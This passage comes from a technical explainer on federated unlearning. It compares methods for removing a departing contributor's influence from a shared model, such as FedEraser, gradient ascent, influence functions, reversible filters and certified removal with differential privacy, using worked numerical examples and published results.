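Fraunhofer's example is a shared model of a milling machine, where one company's data covers motor failures and another's covers broken milling heads. Janosch Haber of Fujitsu Research expects a partner's departure to have hardly any negative effect in general. That seems optimistic here, because if the only company with data on broken heads leaves, the model should become worse at predicting them. Florian Zimmer of Fraunhofer ISST accepts that some loss of quality can be unavoidable. Neither gives figures for accuracy or time. Going back to the point where the leaver joined also saves work only if they joined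 late. Partners in a new consortium often start together, so removing one of them this way means starting over.

A consortium can plan for a partner's departure. If one partner's licence runs for only three years, the others could train without it at first and bring it in for the last 20 rounds. That partner would have less time to improve the model, but removing its influence would take much less work.

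Many groups would only fine-tune a public model together, as the AISB companies did with their protein model. To remove a contributor, they would only have to repeat the fine-tuning without that contributor's data. Contributors whose data went into a large language model's original training are much worse off, because retraining would mean repeating all of that training, which may be impractical.

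The remaining contributors have to consider correcting the model instead of retraining it if they have deleted their data, cannot spare their systems for another month, or refuse to pay for the same training twice.

### FedEraser keeps the old lengths and recomputes the directions

Liu and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind in 2020 and called it FedEraser. It tries to correct the plain replay of stored updates, which are partly reactions to the leaver, by asking the remaining contributors for new ones. They do less work than in a full retraining. The method works as follows:

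1. During the original training, the coordinator stores every contributor's update from regular intervals, such as every second round.
2. After a withdrawal, it returns to the starting parameters. For the first stored round, it reuses the remaining contributors' old updates, because the leaver had not yet affected the model from which they were calculated.
3. For each later stored round $t$, it sends the corrected model to the remaining contributors. Each contributor $k$ trains for a shorter time than originally and returns a new update $\hat\Delta_t^k$.
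4. The coordinator stretches or shrinks the new update to the length of the stored one, $\Delta_t^k$:

$$\tilde\Delta_t^k = \lVert \Delta_t^k \rVert \, \frac{\hat\Delta_t^k}{\lVert \hat\Delta_t^k \rVert}$$

5. It averages these corrected updates, adds the average to the model and goes on to the next stored round.

The length $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ measures how far an update moves the parameters. The method assumes that a short training run is enough to find the right direction, and it uses the length of the stored update as the distance to move. With half the rounds and half the training in each, it should be four times as fast as retraining. Anyone implementing the method should check the average in step 5, because the printed formula divides by the number of remaining contributors. The weights already add up to one, so this division would make every step far too small.

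Liu and colleagues compared FedEraser with the plain replay in their CIFAR-10 test with 20 contributors. FedEraser's accuracy on the test images was within about half a percentage point of the retrained model's, and it took 12.5 minutes, a quarter of the time retraining took. On the departing contributor's images, FedEraser scored 55.6% and the retrained model scored 57.7%.

They also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. The attack's F1 score, which combines how many members it finds with how often the records it flags are members, fell from 0.951 on the original model to 0.629, slightly below its score on the retrained model. On census records, the average angle between the last-layer parameters and those of the retrained model was 4 degrees for FedEraser and 10.6 degrees for the plain replay.

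FedEraser is not always faster than retraining. In the experiments that *FedUP* reports, it took 1,587 seconds to achieve the desired effect on CIFAR-10, while retraining took only 936. On news texts, FedEraser was faster, at 635 seconds against 859. Skipping rounds doesn't save time if the model then needs more training to become good enough.

In the example with A, B and C, FedEraser gives the same wrong answer as the replay. The first round again brings the number to 0.75. In the second, A's training from 0.75 would lower the number by 0.375, and B's would raise it by 1.125. The coordinator keeps these directions but restores the old lengths of 1 and 0.5, so A moves by −1 and B by +0.5. The number ends at 0.5 instead of 1.125. The answer matches the replay's because a single parameter can only move up or down, and neither contributor's direction has changed.

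Over more rounds, the corrected directions do help. After ten rounds, the plain replay had reached −8.5, while FedEraser stays between about −0.5 and 1.2 because A starts pulling the number up whenever it falls below 0. But the old lengths are too large, so the number keeps jumping back and forth instead of settling near the retrained value of 1.5. FedEraser works much better on a real network, probably because a direction across millions of parameters contains far more information.

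Romandini and colleagues point out that FedEraser only has to correct the rounds after the leaver first took part, so it can also start from a checkpoint. According to *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2024), Crab reduces storage by keeping updates only from the contributors that mattered most, and it starts correcting from the least affected ones. FedRecover has the coordinator estimate most of the new updates from the stored history, so the remaining contributors have less to compute.

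### The leaver undoes its own training

If the coordinator stored nothing, the leaver can do much of the removal itself, as long as it still has its data. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues proposed this for small groups of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (2022). The leaver adjusts the model to raise its error on the leaver's data, using gradient ascent, whereas ordinary training lowers that error.

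Unlimited gradient ascent would ruin the model, because the error can grow without end. Halimi and colleagues therefore keep the parameters close to the average of the other contributors' latest models. The leaver can calculate this average by itself from the final shared model $w_T$ and the model $w^u$ it sent in for the last round. With $N$ equally weighted contributors, the average is

$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{N w_T - w^u}{N-1}$$

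The leaver starts from $w_{\text{ref}}$ and repeatedly takes a small step that raises its error $F_u$:

$$w \leftarrow P\left(w + \eta \nabla F_u(w)\right)$$

If a step takes the parameters more than $\delta$ from $w_{\text{ref}}$, $P$ pulls them back to that distance. The leaver then sends the result to the coordinator, and the remaining contributors train it for a few more rounds to repair any damage.

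In the example, C sent 5.5 in round two and the shared number became 3, so the average of the others is (3 × 3 − 5.5) / 2 = 1.75. C's error is lowest at 9, so C raises its error by pushing the number down to the limit. The number would end at 1.125 only if the limit were exactly 0.625, which nobody could know without retraining. Halimi and colleagues set the limit to a third of the average distance between $w_{\text{ref}}$ and a random model. This is a rule of thumb, so the extra rounds by the remaining contributors matter a great deal.

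To test the method, the researchers planted a backdoor in the model. With five contributors, they added a small pattern and a false label to two thirds of the departing contributor's images, so the shared model learned to misclassify any image with that pattern. On handwritten digits, after gradient ascent and one round of further training, the model classified 95.3% of normal images correctly and the backdoor worked on 11.4% of images. Retraining took more than five rounds to do as well. To reach 98.1% on normal images, the contributors had to send 167 megabytes of updates, compared with 453 for retraining. The largest saving in these experiments was 24-fold. In *FedUP*'s later comparison, however, the method took 1,628 seconds on CIFAR-10, even longer than FedEraser.

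A contributor's influence can also return during the repair. In *Subspace based Federated Unlearning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler form of gradient ascent on CIFAR-100 with ten contributors. It reduced the success rate of a planted backdoor from 90% to 7% in a ResNet, a common type of image network. After the remaining contributors trained the model for ten rounds, the rate rose to 62%, although none of them had backdoored images. Li and colleagues explain that the model was still close to its original state and easily returned to it. A consortium that uses gradient ascent should therefore test the model again after the last repair round.

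Newer methods try to prevent this return or reduce the damage. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) restricts later training so that it cannot move the model back towards its original state. *FedCARE* (2026) gives the leaver a generator of artificial examples that stand in for the other contributors' data, and the leaver avoids steps that would raise the model's error on them. *FedQUIT* (2024) replaces gradient ascent with a single round in which the leaver trains the model to imitate an altered version of itself.

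All of these methods need the departing contributor's data and cooperation. A hospital that leaves for privacy reasons may be glad to help, but a bank that now belongs to a competitor may not be. The other contributors may also not want to build on a model that the bank has just modified.

### Subtracting the updates and repairing the damage

Wu and colleagues designed a method that the coordinator can carry out without any contributor's help. It subtracts the leaver's share of all past updates from the final model:

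$$M' = M - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \Delta_t^u$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $\Delta_t^u$ is the leaver's update in round $t$. As the example with three contributors showed, subtraction alone badly distorts the model, so the coordinator then repairs it by distillation. The coordinator runs unlabelled examples through the original model and trains the distorted model to give the same probabilities.

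The original model calculates a score $z_i$ for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature $T$ spreads the probabilities more evenly. Suppose a handwritten digit gets a score of 4 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for "3". The probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 4. The second set makes it clearer that this 7 looks more like a 1 than a 3, so the damaged model can learn more from each example.

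The coordinator needs the leaver's updates from every round and suitable unlabelled data. Public photographs may work for an image classifier, but there are hardly any public payment records. Li and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 with a small network. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 18.8% after subtraction and recovered to 72.3% after distillation, compared with 74.9% for retraining. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.5%.

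The result looks good, but a backdoor is unusually easy for this method to remove. Wu and colleagues argue that it won't pass from the original model to the repaired one, because the unlabelled examples do not contain the pattern that triggers it. Ordinary knowledge can pass between them. Suppose one bank taught the fraud model to recognise a certain kind of stolen-card payment. Whenever such a payment appears among the unlabelled examples, the original model flags it, and the repaired model learns to do the same. In the example with A, B and C, subtraction gives 0.33, but copying the original model would pull the number back towards 3.

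Distillation is therefore better suited to a consortium that wants to remove a planted backdoor than to a company that wants its rivals to lose what they learned from its data.

### Changing only what the others do not use

Gradient ascent damages the model for everyone because the model uses many of the same parameters for the leaver's data and the others' data. Li and colleagues try to limit the leaver's changes to those that don't affect the others' results. A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of parameters $W$, so changing the table by $\Delta W$ changes the output by $\Delta W x$. The method looks for changes that keep $\Delta W x$ close to zero on the remaining contributors' inputs.

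Suppose a small layer has two inputs. The remaining contributors' examples use only the first, while the leaver's examples use both. The leaver wants to lower the first parameter by 0.4 and the second by 0.3. The method cancels the first change and keeps the second, so nothing changes for the others. In a real layer, the directions are usually mixtures of many inputs, but the principle is the same:

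1. Each remaining contributor runs some of its examples through the model and sends the resulting inputs for each layer to the coordinator, after multiplying them by random factors as a privacy measure.
2. The coordinator finds the main directions in these inputs with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Together they form a subspace $S$.
3. The leaver calculates a change $g$ that raises its own error.
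4. The coordinator removes the part of $g$ that lies in $S$ and adds the rest to the model: $w' = w + (g - \text{proj}_S\, g)$.

The later version in *Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the subspace from the directions in which the remaining contributors would train the model. Every contributor needs to do only one round of local training, and the coordinator needs no stored history.

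The 2023 experiments compared several methods on CIFAR-100 after 100 rounds of training with ten contributors. For a small network, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy after removal | Backdoor after removal | Accuracy after repair | Backdoor after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 37.5% | 97.8% | | |
| Full retraining | 38.3% | 0.0% | | |
| Subtraction, then distillation | 2.5% | 0.0% | 27.1% | 0.0% |
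| Simple gradient ascent | 20.1% | 1.4% | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Subspace method | 36.3% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 14.4% |

The subspace method did little damage here, but after ten rounds of repair the backdoor still worked on 14.4% of images. Li and colleagues count anything under 10% as successful removal, so the method failed by their standard. It did better on the ResNet, where the backdoor worked on 0.9% of images after repair. But the ResNet's accuracy first fell from 39.7% to 26.8%, so the repair rounds may still be necessary.

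A deeper problem is that the method protects everything the leaver has in common with the others. *EASE* (2026) explicitly separates directions that only the leaver uses, which it considers safe to erase, from directions that the leaver shares with those who stay. Protecting the shared directions is sensible if the others would have learned the same material anyway, but even then a retrained model could have learned it less well or differently. In the example, only one number can change, and all three contributors use it. The method would leave it at 3, even though C had moved it by 1.875.

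Much the same could happen to the five banks, because their payment records are so similar. A company that contributed something unusual, like the data on broken milling heads, has a better chance of having its influence removed.

### Estimating the retrained model from the curvature

Influence functions offer a way to estimate where the model would have ended up without the leaver. At the end of successful training, the contributors' pulls on the parameters roughly cancel out. Once the leaver's pull is gone, the others move the model to a new balance. The distance depends on the curvature, meaning how quickly the error rises when the parameters change. The standard estimate is

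$$w_{\text{new}} \approx w + H^{-1} \frac{n_u}{n} \nabla F_u(w)$$

Here $\nabla F_u$ is the slope of the leaver's error, $n_u/n$ is the leaver's share of the data, and $H$ is a table of curvatures called the Hessian. For a model with 11 million parameters, the Hessian has about 121 trillion entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert directly.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* with a method they call HF-KCU. It uses conjugate gradients, a procedure that approximates $H^{-1}\nabla F_u$ in a few steps without computing $H$ in full. Each step takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradient calculations, and they use ten steps. The departing contributor runs the calculation on its own data, and the remaining contributors do nothing. The method doesn't require any stored updates.

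In the example, A, B and C have settled at 4 after many rounds, and without C the number would settle at 1.5. If each contributor's error is half the square of the distance from its target, the curvature is 1 and the slope of C's error at 4 is −5. C has a third of the weight, so the estimate is 4 − 5/3 ≈ 2.33. This moves in the right direction but not far enough, because the estimate uses the curvature from when C was still present. With only A's and B's curvature, the estimate would be exactly 1.5.

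Mahdavi and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, which would raise the number to 5.67, closer to C's target. An engineer who copies it could strengthen the influence that the departing contributor wants removed.

The main HF-KCU experiment removed one of ten contributors, with about a tenth of the data, from a CIFAR-10 classifier. HF-KCU was 47.75 times as fast as retraining. Its accuracy was 71.16%, compared with 71.76% for the original model and 70.79% for the retrained one. (The abstract mistakenly gives 71.76% as the retrained model's accuracy.) Since the original and retrained models differ by only about one point, accuracy cannot show whether the method removed anything. The success rate of a membership inference attack is better evidence. It fell from 85% to 49.9%, almost the same as on the retrained model.

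HF-KCU did much worse on the planted backdoor. It reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 84.4% to 71.4%, while retraining reduced it to 9.6%. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest using HF-KCU as a first defence and retraining later, since HF-KCU took 4 seconds and retraining took 31 minutes. But HF-KCU would give little protection in the meantime, because most attacks still succeeded after it was applied.

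One reason may be that the method, as described, caps the leaver's correction at 1% of the length of the whole parameter list as a safety limit. The coordinator then multiplies the correction by the leaver's share of the data, so removing a leaver who held a tenth of the data could move the model by only about 0.1%. The cap prevents damage to the model, but it may also make the correction too small to remove the leaver's influence.

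The reported distance from the retrained model does not establish whether the contributor's influence was removed. The main text gives it as 0.032 of the length of the retrained model's parameter vector, but an appendix lists 1.409 for the same method, which is about the distance expected between two unrelated sets of parameters of equal length. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that two networks can behave alike with very different parameters, so they prefer to compare the models' answers. On ordinary test images, their model's answers were very close to the retrained model's.

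The method also became less accurate in larger federations. With 200 contributors, it reached 34.1% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for retraining. The estimate should work best when the departing contributor supplied a small share of the data and the model has finished training and behaves smoothly around its final parameters. Mahdavi and colleagues prove an error bound under such conditions, but neural networks do not generally satisfy them.

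### A filter that someone can take out again

*FedUP* leaves all the original parameters in place. It divides the model into a feature extractor, which converts an image or text into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which converts that list into an answer. It then inserts a small network, the filter, between them. The filter learns to let through what the classifier needs for the remaining contributors' data and to block the rest.

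After a withdrawal, the remaining contributors run their data through the feature extractor and group similar results into clusters. They add random noise to the centre of each cluster and send the noisy centres to the coordinator once. The coordinator then trains only the filter, giving equal weight to keeping the classifier accurate and to changing the centres as little as possible as they pass through the filter. The experiments on removing a whole contributor used 80 clusters for every 100 examples. Many centres must therefore have represented a single record, so the remaining contributors depend heavily on the noise for their privacy.

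This took 6.3 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 936 for retraining, and the contributors sent 11.5 megabytes instead of 1,538. In these tests, the leaver had trained on false labels, and a successful method had to stop the model from reproducing them. All the methods did this about equally well, but they differed in what else happened to the model:

| Method | Accuracy on retained data, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on retained data, CIFAR-100 | Success of membership attack, CIFAR-100 |
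|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 58% | 27% | 26% |
| FedEraser | 46% | 15% | 49% |
| Halimi and colleagues' method | 57% | 13% | 32% |
| FedUP's filter | 57% | 26% | 69% |

The filter preserved accuracy almost as well as retraining, while the two older methods lost about half their accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder task than the ones on which they originally had good results. But the membership inference attack succeeded far more often against the filtered model than against the others, at 69% compared with 26% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only six points. The filtered model had stopped giving the leaver's false answers, but it still seems to have responded differently to the leaver's records than to unfamiliar ones.

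This method suppresses an influence without removing it. In the example, a filter could subtract 1.875 from the shared number and show users exactly 1.125, but the stored number would still be 3. Anyone with the parameters can remove the filter and restore the old model. *FedUP* presents this as an advantage, which it is if a contributor changes its mind or a court decides that the contributor had no right to withdraw.

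For a privately hosted service, where people only ever see the model's answers, a perfect filter is arguably as good as removing the contributor's influence, as long as the operator keeps the filter on and protects the parameters. It doesn't help in a consortium like AISB, where every member has its own copy of the model. A rival also keeps the improved feature extractor that the leaver's data helped to train, and may benefit from it when fine-tuning the model for something new. A filter therefore meets a leaver's demand to block certain outputs, but not a demand to remove the data's influence from the model.

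A filter is most useful as a temporary measure. The coordinator could install one within minutes of a withdrawal and keep it in place while the remaining contributors prepare to retrain. The agreement should set a deadline for retraining, because the remaining contributors will have little reason to hurry once the visible problem is gone.

### Choosing a method

The evidence for these corrections is too weak for any of them to replace retraining when the remaining contributors have the resources to retrain. The choice of correction also depends on what kind of influence the departing contributor wants removed. Most tests used backdoors or false labels, because these are easy to measure. The knowledge that a bank or drug company contributes is mostly correct and overlaps with what the other contributors know, so it is probably harder to separate.

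The experiments also used small models. The largest language model was TinyBERT, a text classifier that *FedUP* used to sort news articles by topic. Mahdavi and colleagues leave large language models to future work and warn that for a model with a billion parameters, even the ten steps of their calculation may need more memory than a graphics processor has. The results are therefore weak evidence that these methods would work on a model with billions of parameters. A consortium with such a model should first try one of them on a version small enough to retrain.

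These approximate methods cannot give a departing contributor a proven limit on how much of its influence remains. A contributor that needs such a limit has to insist on retraining or on a method that adds carefully measured noise.

| Method | Stored history | Leaver's help | Remaining contributors' work | Model size | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | None | No | All rounds | Any that they can afford to train twice | Exact |
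| Return to a checkpoint | Shared model from before the leaver first trained | No | All rounds since then | Same as for full retraining | Exact |
| FedEraser | Everyone's updates at regular intervals | No | Short training for each stored round | Small networks | Approximate; much lower accuracy on harder tasks |
| Bounded gradient ascent | Only the latest models | Yes, with its data | A few rounds of repair | 1.7 million parameters | Approximate; test again after the repair |
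| Subtraction and distillation | All of the leaver's updates, plus unlabelled data | No | None | Small networks | Approximate; ordinary knowledge may return |
| Subspace method | None | Yes, with its data | One local round, then perhaps repair | Small networks | Approximate; shared knowledge stays |
| Influence function (HF-KCU) | None | Yes, with its data | None | Up to 11 million parameters | Approximate; the backdoor largely survived |
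| Reversible filter (FedUP) | None | No | One upload | About 21 million parameters | Suppression only |

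## Removing a contributor with a proven bound

Certified removal puts a proven limit on what any test could find of a removed contributor's influence, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Tests with backdoors or membership attacks can show that one kind of trace has gone, but another test might still find something. The proof behind certified removal usually requires random noise in the model, and it holds only if the training met certain conditions. Both requirements tend to be a greater burden with a few large contributors than with many small ones.

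### What the guarantee means

Let $D$ be everyone's data and $D_{-u}$ the same data without contributor $u$. A removal procedure is certified at level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every set $O$ of possible models,

$$P[\text{Remove}(\text{Train}(D), u) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\text{Train}(D_{-u}) \in O] + \delta$$

and if the same is true with the two probabilities exchanged.

The set $O$ can stand for any outcome someone might check, such as all the models that would flag a particular payment as fraud. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which the two probabilities may differ, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions. If both are zero, the removal is exact.

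With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose 20% of retraining runs without a bank's data would produce a model that flags the payment. After certified removal, the probability of such a model must lie between about 7% and 54%.

The guarantee also limits what an observer can work out. Suppose someone knows that a model came either from removal or from retraining, and at first thinks both equally likely. If $\delta$ is negligible, this is how sure they can become after studying the model:

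| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | Greatest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 10 therefore promises very little, although a supplier could still truthfully call the removal certified.

In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out that the definition can use any reference procedure that never sees the leaver's data, including ordinary retraining, as in the formula above. They mostly use a weaker version, in which the reference is a model retrained without the leaver and then put through the same noisy removal procedure. This protects the leaver just as well, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a coordinator could satisfy it perfectly by replacing the whole model with random numbers.

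### Limiting everyone's influence from the start

A consortium can get a guarantee by using differential privacy to limit every contributor's influence throughout training. In each round, the coordinator shortens any update that is longer than a fixed limit $C$, adds the updates together, and adds enough random noise to hide any one of them. When a contributor leaves, the coordinator can keep the current model and stop asking for that contributor's updates. The consortium has to choose this method before training starts because, as Romandini and colleagues note, differential privacy is hard to add to training that is already under way.

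The protection has to cover all of a contributor's data. Differential privacy often covers only single records, which limits the effect of one patient's scan on the model but may still let a hospital's 10,000 scans together have a large effect. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes a contributor-level version, which treats all of a contributor's data as one unit.

If several contributors leave, the guarantee gets weaker. Koloskova and colleagues give the standard bound for $k$ departures:

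$$(\varepsilon, \delta) \;\rightarrow\; (k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$$

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. If one leaves, any outcome is at most about 2.7 times as likely with it as without it. If five leave, the factor grows to $e^5$, about 148, and $\delta$ grows to 0.7%. If all ten left, $\delta$ would be above 1, and the bound would be meaningless. A calculation for the exact type of noise can give somewhat tighter bounds. Record-level protection doesn't help a departing hospital because, by the same formula, a hospital with 10,000 records would have an overall $\varepsilon$ of 10,000.

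The group bound also shows why five banks would lose so much accuracy for this protection. If no bank may influence the model much, all five together can't influence it much either. Under the same settings, the probability of any outcome for their model is at most 148 times the probability for a model trained on none of their data, plus 0.7%. If a model without their data had a one-in-a-million chance of catching 90% of fraud, the banks' model would have less than a 1% chance. With a million phones, the factor is $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is no real limit, so the phones together can teach the model a great deal even though no single phone has much influence.

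The practical problem is that the noise has to hide one whole contributor, however many there are. For a single round at these settings, the standard formula gives noise of typical size $4.85C$ in each parameter of the summed update. The coordinator then divides the sum by the number of contributors, which reduces the noise to about $0.0005C$ per parameter with 10,000 phones but only to $0.97C$ with five banks. At that level, the noise in one parameter is almost as large as the longest update a bank may send for the whole model. Further rounds require more noise, which also favors phones, because each one takes part in few rounds while a bank would normally take part in all of them.

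Even 100 contributors can be too few for contributor-level differential privacy to work well. Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022) tried it in *SIFU* with 100 contributors and the limit $C$ that worked best, but left the results out of their main charts because they were so poor. They point out that differential privacy protects every contributor, whereas a removal method only has to deal with those who leave. A consortium that uses differential privacy therefore accepts worse results from the start, even if no one ever leaves.

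### SIFU: going back to a round with little influence

Fraboni and colleagues instead add the noise after a contributor asks to leave. Their method, SIFU, short for sequential informed federated unlearning, works as follows:

1. In every round $s$, the coordinator calculates $\Delta_u(s)$, the distance by which the averaged update would have changed without contributor $u$.
2. It combines these distances into a bound on the contributor's total influence after $n$ rounds:

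$$\Psi_u(n) = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} B^{(n-s-1)E}\, \Delta_u(s)$$

3. When $u$ leaves, the coordinator loads the model from the last round in which $\Psi_u$ was below a limit that the consortium has set.
4. It adds random noise to every parameter, with a typical size of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\, \Psi_u$$

5. The remaining contributors resume training from there.

Here $E$ is the number of training steps each contributor takes per round, and $B$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two models. The consortium chooses the noise level first, which determines the limit on $\Psi_u$. More noise lets the coordinator return to a later round but damages the model more.

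The method needs neither the departing contributor's data nor its help. The coordinator stores one number and one checkpoint per contributor. If the contributors hide their updates from the coordinator, each can calculate and report its own $\Delta_u$, but the consortium then has to trust that figure. When another contributor leaves, the coordinator applies the same rule to the new training history, and the guarantee still covers those who left before.

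Whether old differences fade or grow depends on $B$. For models whose error has a single well-shaped minimum (strongly convex models), $B$ is below 1, so old differences fade. For other convex models, such as ordinary logistic regression, $B$ is 1. For neural networks, the proof gives only $B = 1 + \eta\beta$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error can change, so old differences may grow in every step.

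In the example with A, B and C, leaving out C changes the average by 1.25 in every round. The step size is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, which gives these bounds on C's influence:

| | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| C's actual influence | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| Bound for a strongly convex model ($B$ = 0.75) | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Bound for a convex model ($B$ = 1) | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Bound for a neural network ($B$ = 1.5) | 3.1 | 142 |

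Even the best of these bounds, 2.2, requires noise of typical size 10.6 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. That is more than the distance between A's target of 0 and C's target of 9, so the coordinator would have to go back to the start of training.

For a real network, the bound soon becomes useless. If $B$ were only 1.1 and each contributor took five steps per round, the formula would multiply the effect of the first round by about 14 billion by round 50. A coordinator that applied the bound strictly would almost always have to return to a model from before the leaver first trained.

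Fraboni and colleagues therefore set $B$ to 1 in their experiments with neural networks. They compared the bound with the actual difference between models trained with and without a contributor, and it held in every setting they tried. This is useful evidence, but the guarantee for these networks now rests on observation rather than proof. The proof also assumes that every contributor takes part in every round and uses all its data for each step. In the experiments, only 5 to 20 of the 100 contributors trained in each round, and most of them used small batches.

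Ten contributors left in each of three successive requests. SIFU was 52% faster than retraining on average, while FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. Accuracy on the leavers' data was slightly higher than the retrained model's. Adding the noise to the final model, without first returning to an earlier version, worked on simple tasks, but on harder ones the model never recovered the required accuracy.

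These results used $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 lets probabilities differ by a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, which allows almost anything. The noise formula comes from a theorem that Koloskova and colleagues cite only for $\varepsilon$ below 1. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the exact formula for this kind of noise gives a $\delta$ of about 0.04, four times the stated value. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and the same noise, the limit on $\Psi_u$ would be ten times lower, so the coordinator would have to go back much further and lose much of the time saved.

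A small consortium would also use up the limit sooner. If all contributors have equal amounts of data and take part in every round, leaving out one of 100 changes the average by 1/99 of the distance between that contributor's model and the average. Leaving out one of five banks changes it by a quarter of that distance, about 25 times as much. The banks would have the best chance of a real guarantee with a simple fraud model, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, because its bound levels off instead of growing with every round.

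### Certified removal from neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the shape of the error, which avoids the problem with $B$. They limit the norm of the finished model's parameter vector, then fine-tune the model on only the retained data, limiting the norm of each update and adding noise at every step. These steps never use the leaver's data, so they cannot reintroduce its influence, and the added noise makes it progressively harder to tell which model the process started from. Once they have added enough noise for the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, they use ordinary training to restore the model's performance.

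The noisy steps severely damage the model. In one run on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one further pass through the data, so the model evidently kept something useful. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ = 0.00001, a network of 20,000 parameters reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes, compared with 18 for retraining. It reached 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining, so the advantage was smaller at the higher accuracy.

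The researchers also took a larger image network pretrained on public images and trained only its last few layers. On CIFAR-100, their method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining, which hardly justifies the extra work. Differential privacy for single records, extended to cover all the removed data, never exceeded 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even with $\varepsilon$ set to 50, a value so large that the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless.

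These tests used data held in one place. The method should carry over to a consortium, since the remaining contributors could supply the updates and the coordinator could limit them and add the noise. But every parameter needs noise, which Koloskova and colleagues warn makes very large models harder to handle. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to reduce the damage from noise by treating one block of parameters at a time, and its proof covers all the blocks together. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the complicated error surfaces of modern networks as a key barrier to certified removal.

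Recent work extends certified removal to other kinds of joint training. *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (2025) covers vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop might. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* covers training without a coordinator, in which participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. The leaver estimates a correction from the curvature of the error, adds noise and sends it through the network, and everyone applies an equal share. This took up to 97% less time than retraining, and nobody had to store old updates. But the proof requires strongly convex models, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the leaver has to cooperate.

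### Exact removal through stable training

Some federated methods aim for exact removal, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, and save time by usually avoiding retraining. They rely on stability, meaning that leaving out one contributor only slightly changes the probabilities of the possible training results. Total variation distance measures this change as the largest difference in the probability of any set of results with and without the contributor. If the distance is 0.1, the two probability distributions overlap by 90%, so in principle the coordinator can keep the existing model nine times out of ten.

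Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, achieve this by choosing few contributors. In their method, FATS, the coordinator draws $K$ of the $M$ contributors at random in each of $R$ rounds. When someone leaves, it checks whether it ever chose them. If not, the model stays as it is. Otherwise the coordinator returns to the first round in which the leaver took part and draws again from those who remain. The probability that a departure requires any retraining is at most

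$$\rho = \frac{K R}{M}$$

The only contributors that can leave without any retraining are those the coordinator never chose, and they never improved the model. $KR$ is the total number of times the coordinator chooses a contributor. To keep $\rho$ at 0.5 with 3,000 phones, it can make only 1,500 choices in the whole of training, so at least half the phones never contribute. That may be acceptable, because many phones hold similar data. With ten hospitals, it could make only five choices, too few to justify forming a consortium. If five banks all train in every round, $\rho$ is far above 1 and the method saves nothing.

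Tao and colleagues tested FATS with 100 to 3,550 contributors. Before any removals, it was about as accurate as ordinary federated averaging. On a handwriting dataset, the average removal took less than half as long as retraining. On a set of clothing pictures, a $\rho$ of around 0.5 gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

FATS saves little retraining when a large share of the data is removed. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, repeatedly deleted 20% of all the data, spread over 100 contributors, and FATS had to repeat nearly all of its training each time. It did much better with 200 requests to delete single records, many of which required no retraining.

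*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (October 2026) adds a way to keep some updates that the deleted data affected. During training, each contributor adds noise to its updates, so the same update could have occurred without the deleted record. If it would have been 0.8 times as likely without that record, the method keeps it with 80% probability. Otherwise, the method replaces the update and repeats the training that followed. Done correctly, this produces each possible model with exactly the same probability as retraining, and it cut the total time for removals by up to 56.1%. But it removes individual records, so it suits a hospital whose patients withdraw one by one better than a hospital that withdraws entirely.

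### A simple last layer that allows exact subtraction

Quan and colleagues' own method works for whole contributors, however few there are, if the consortium accepts a simpler model. A frozen public model converts each example into a list of numbers $f$, and the contributors jointly train only the last layer, by ridge regression. This standard method has an exact solution:

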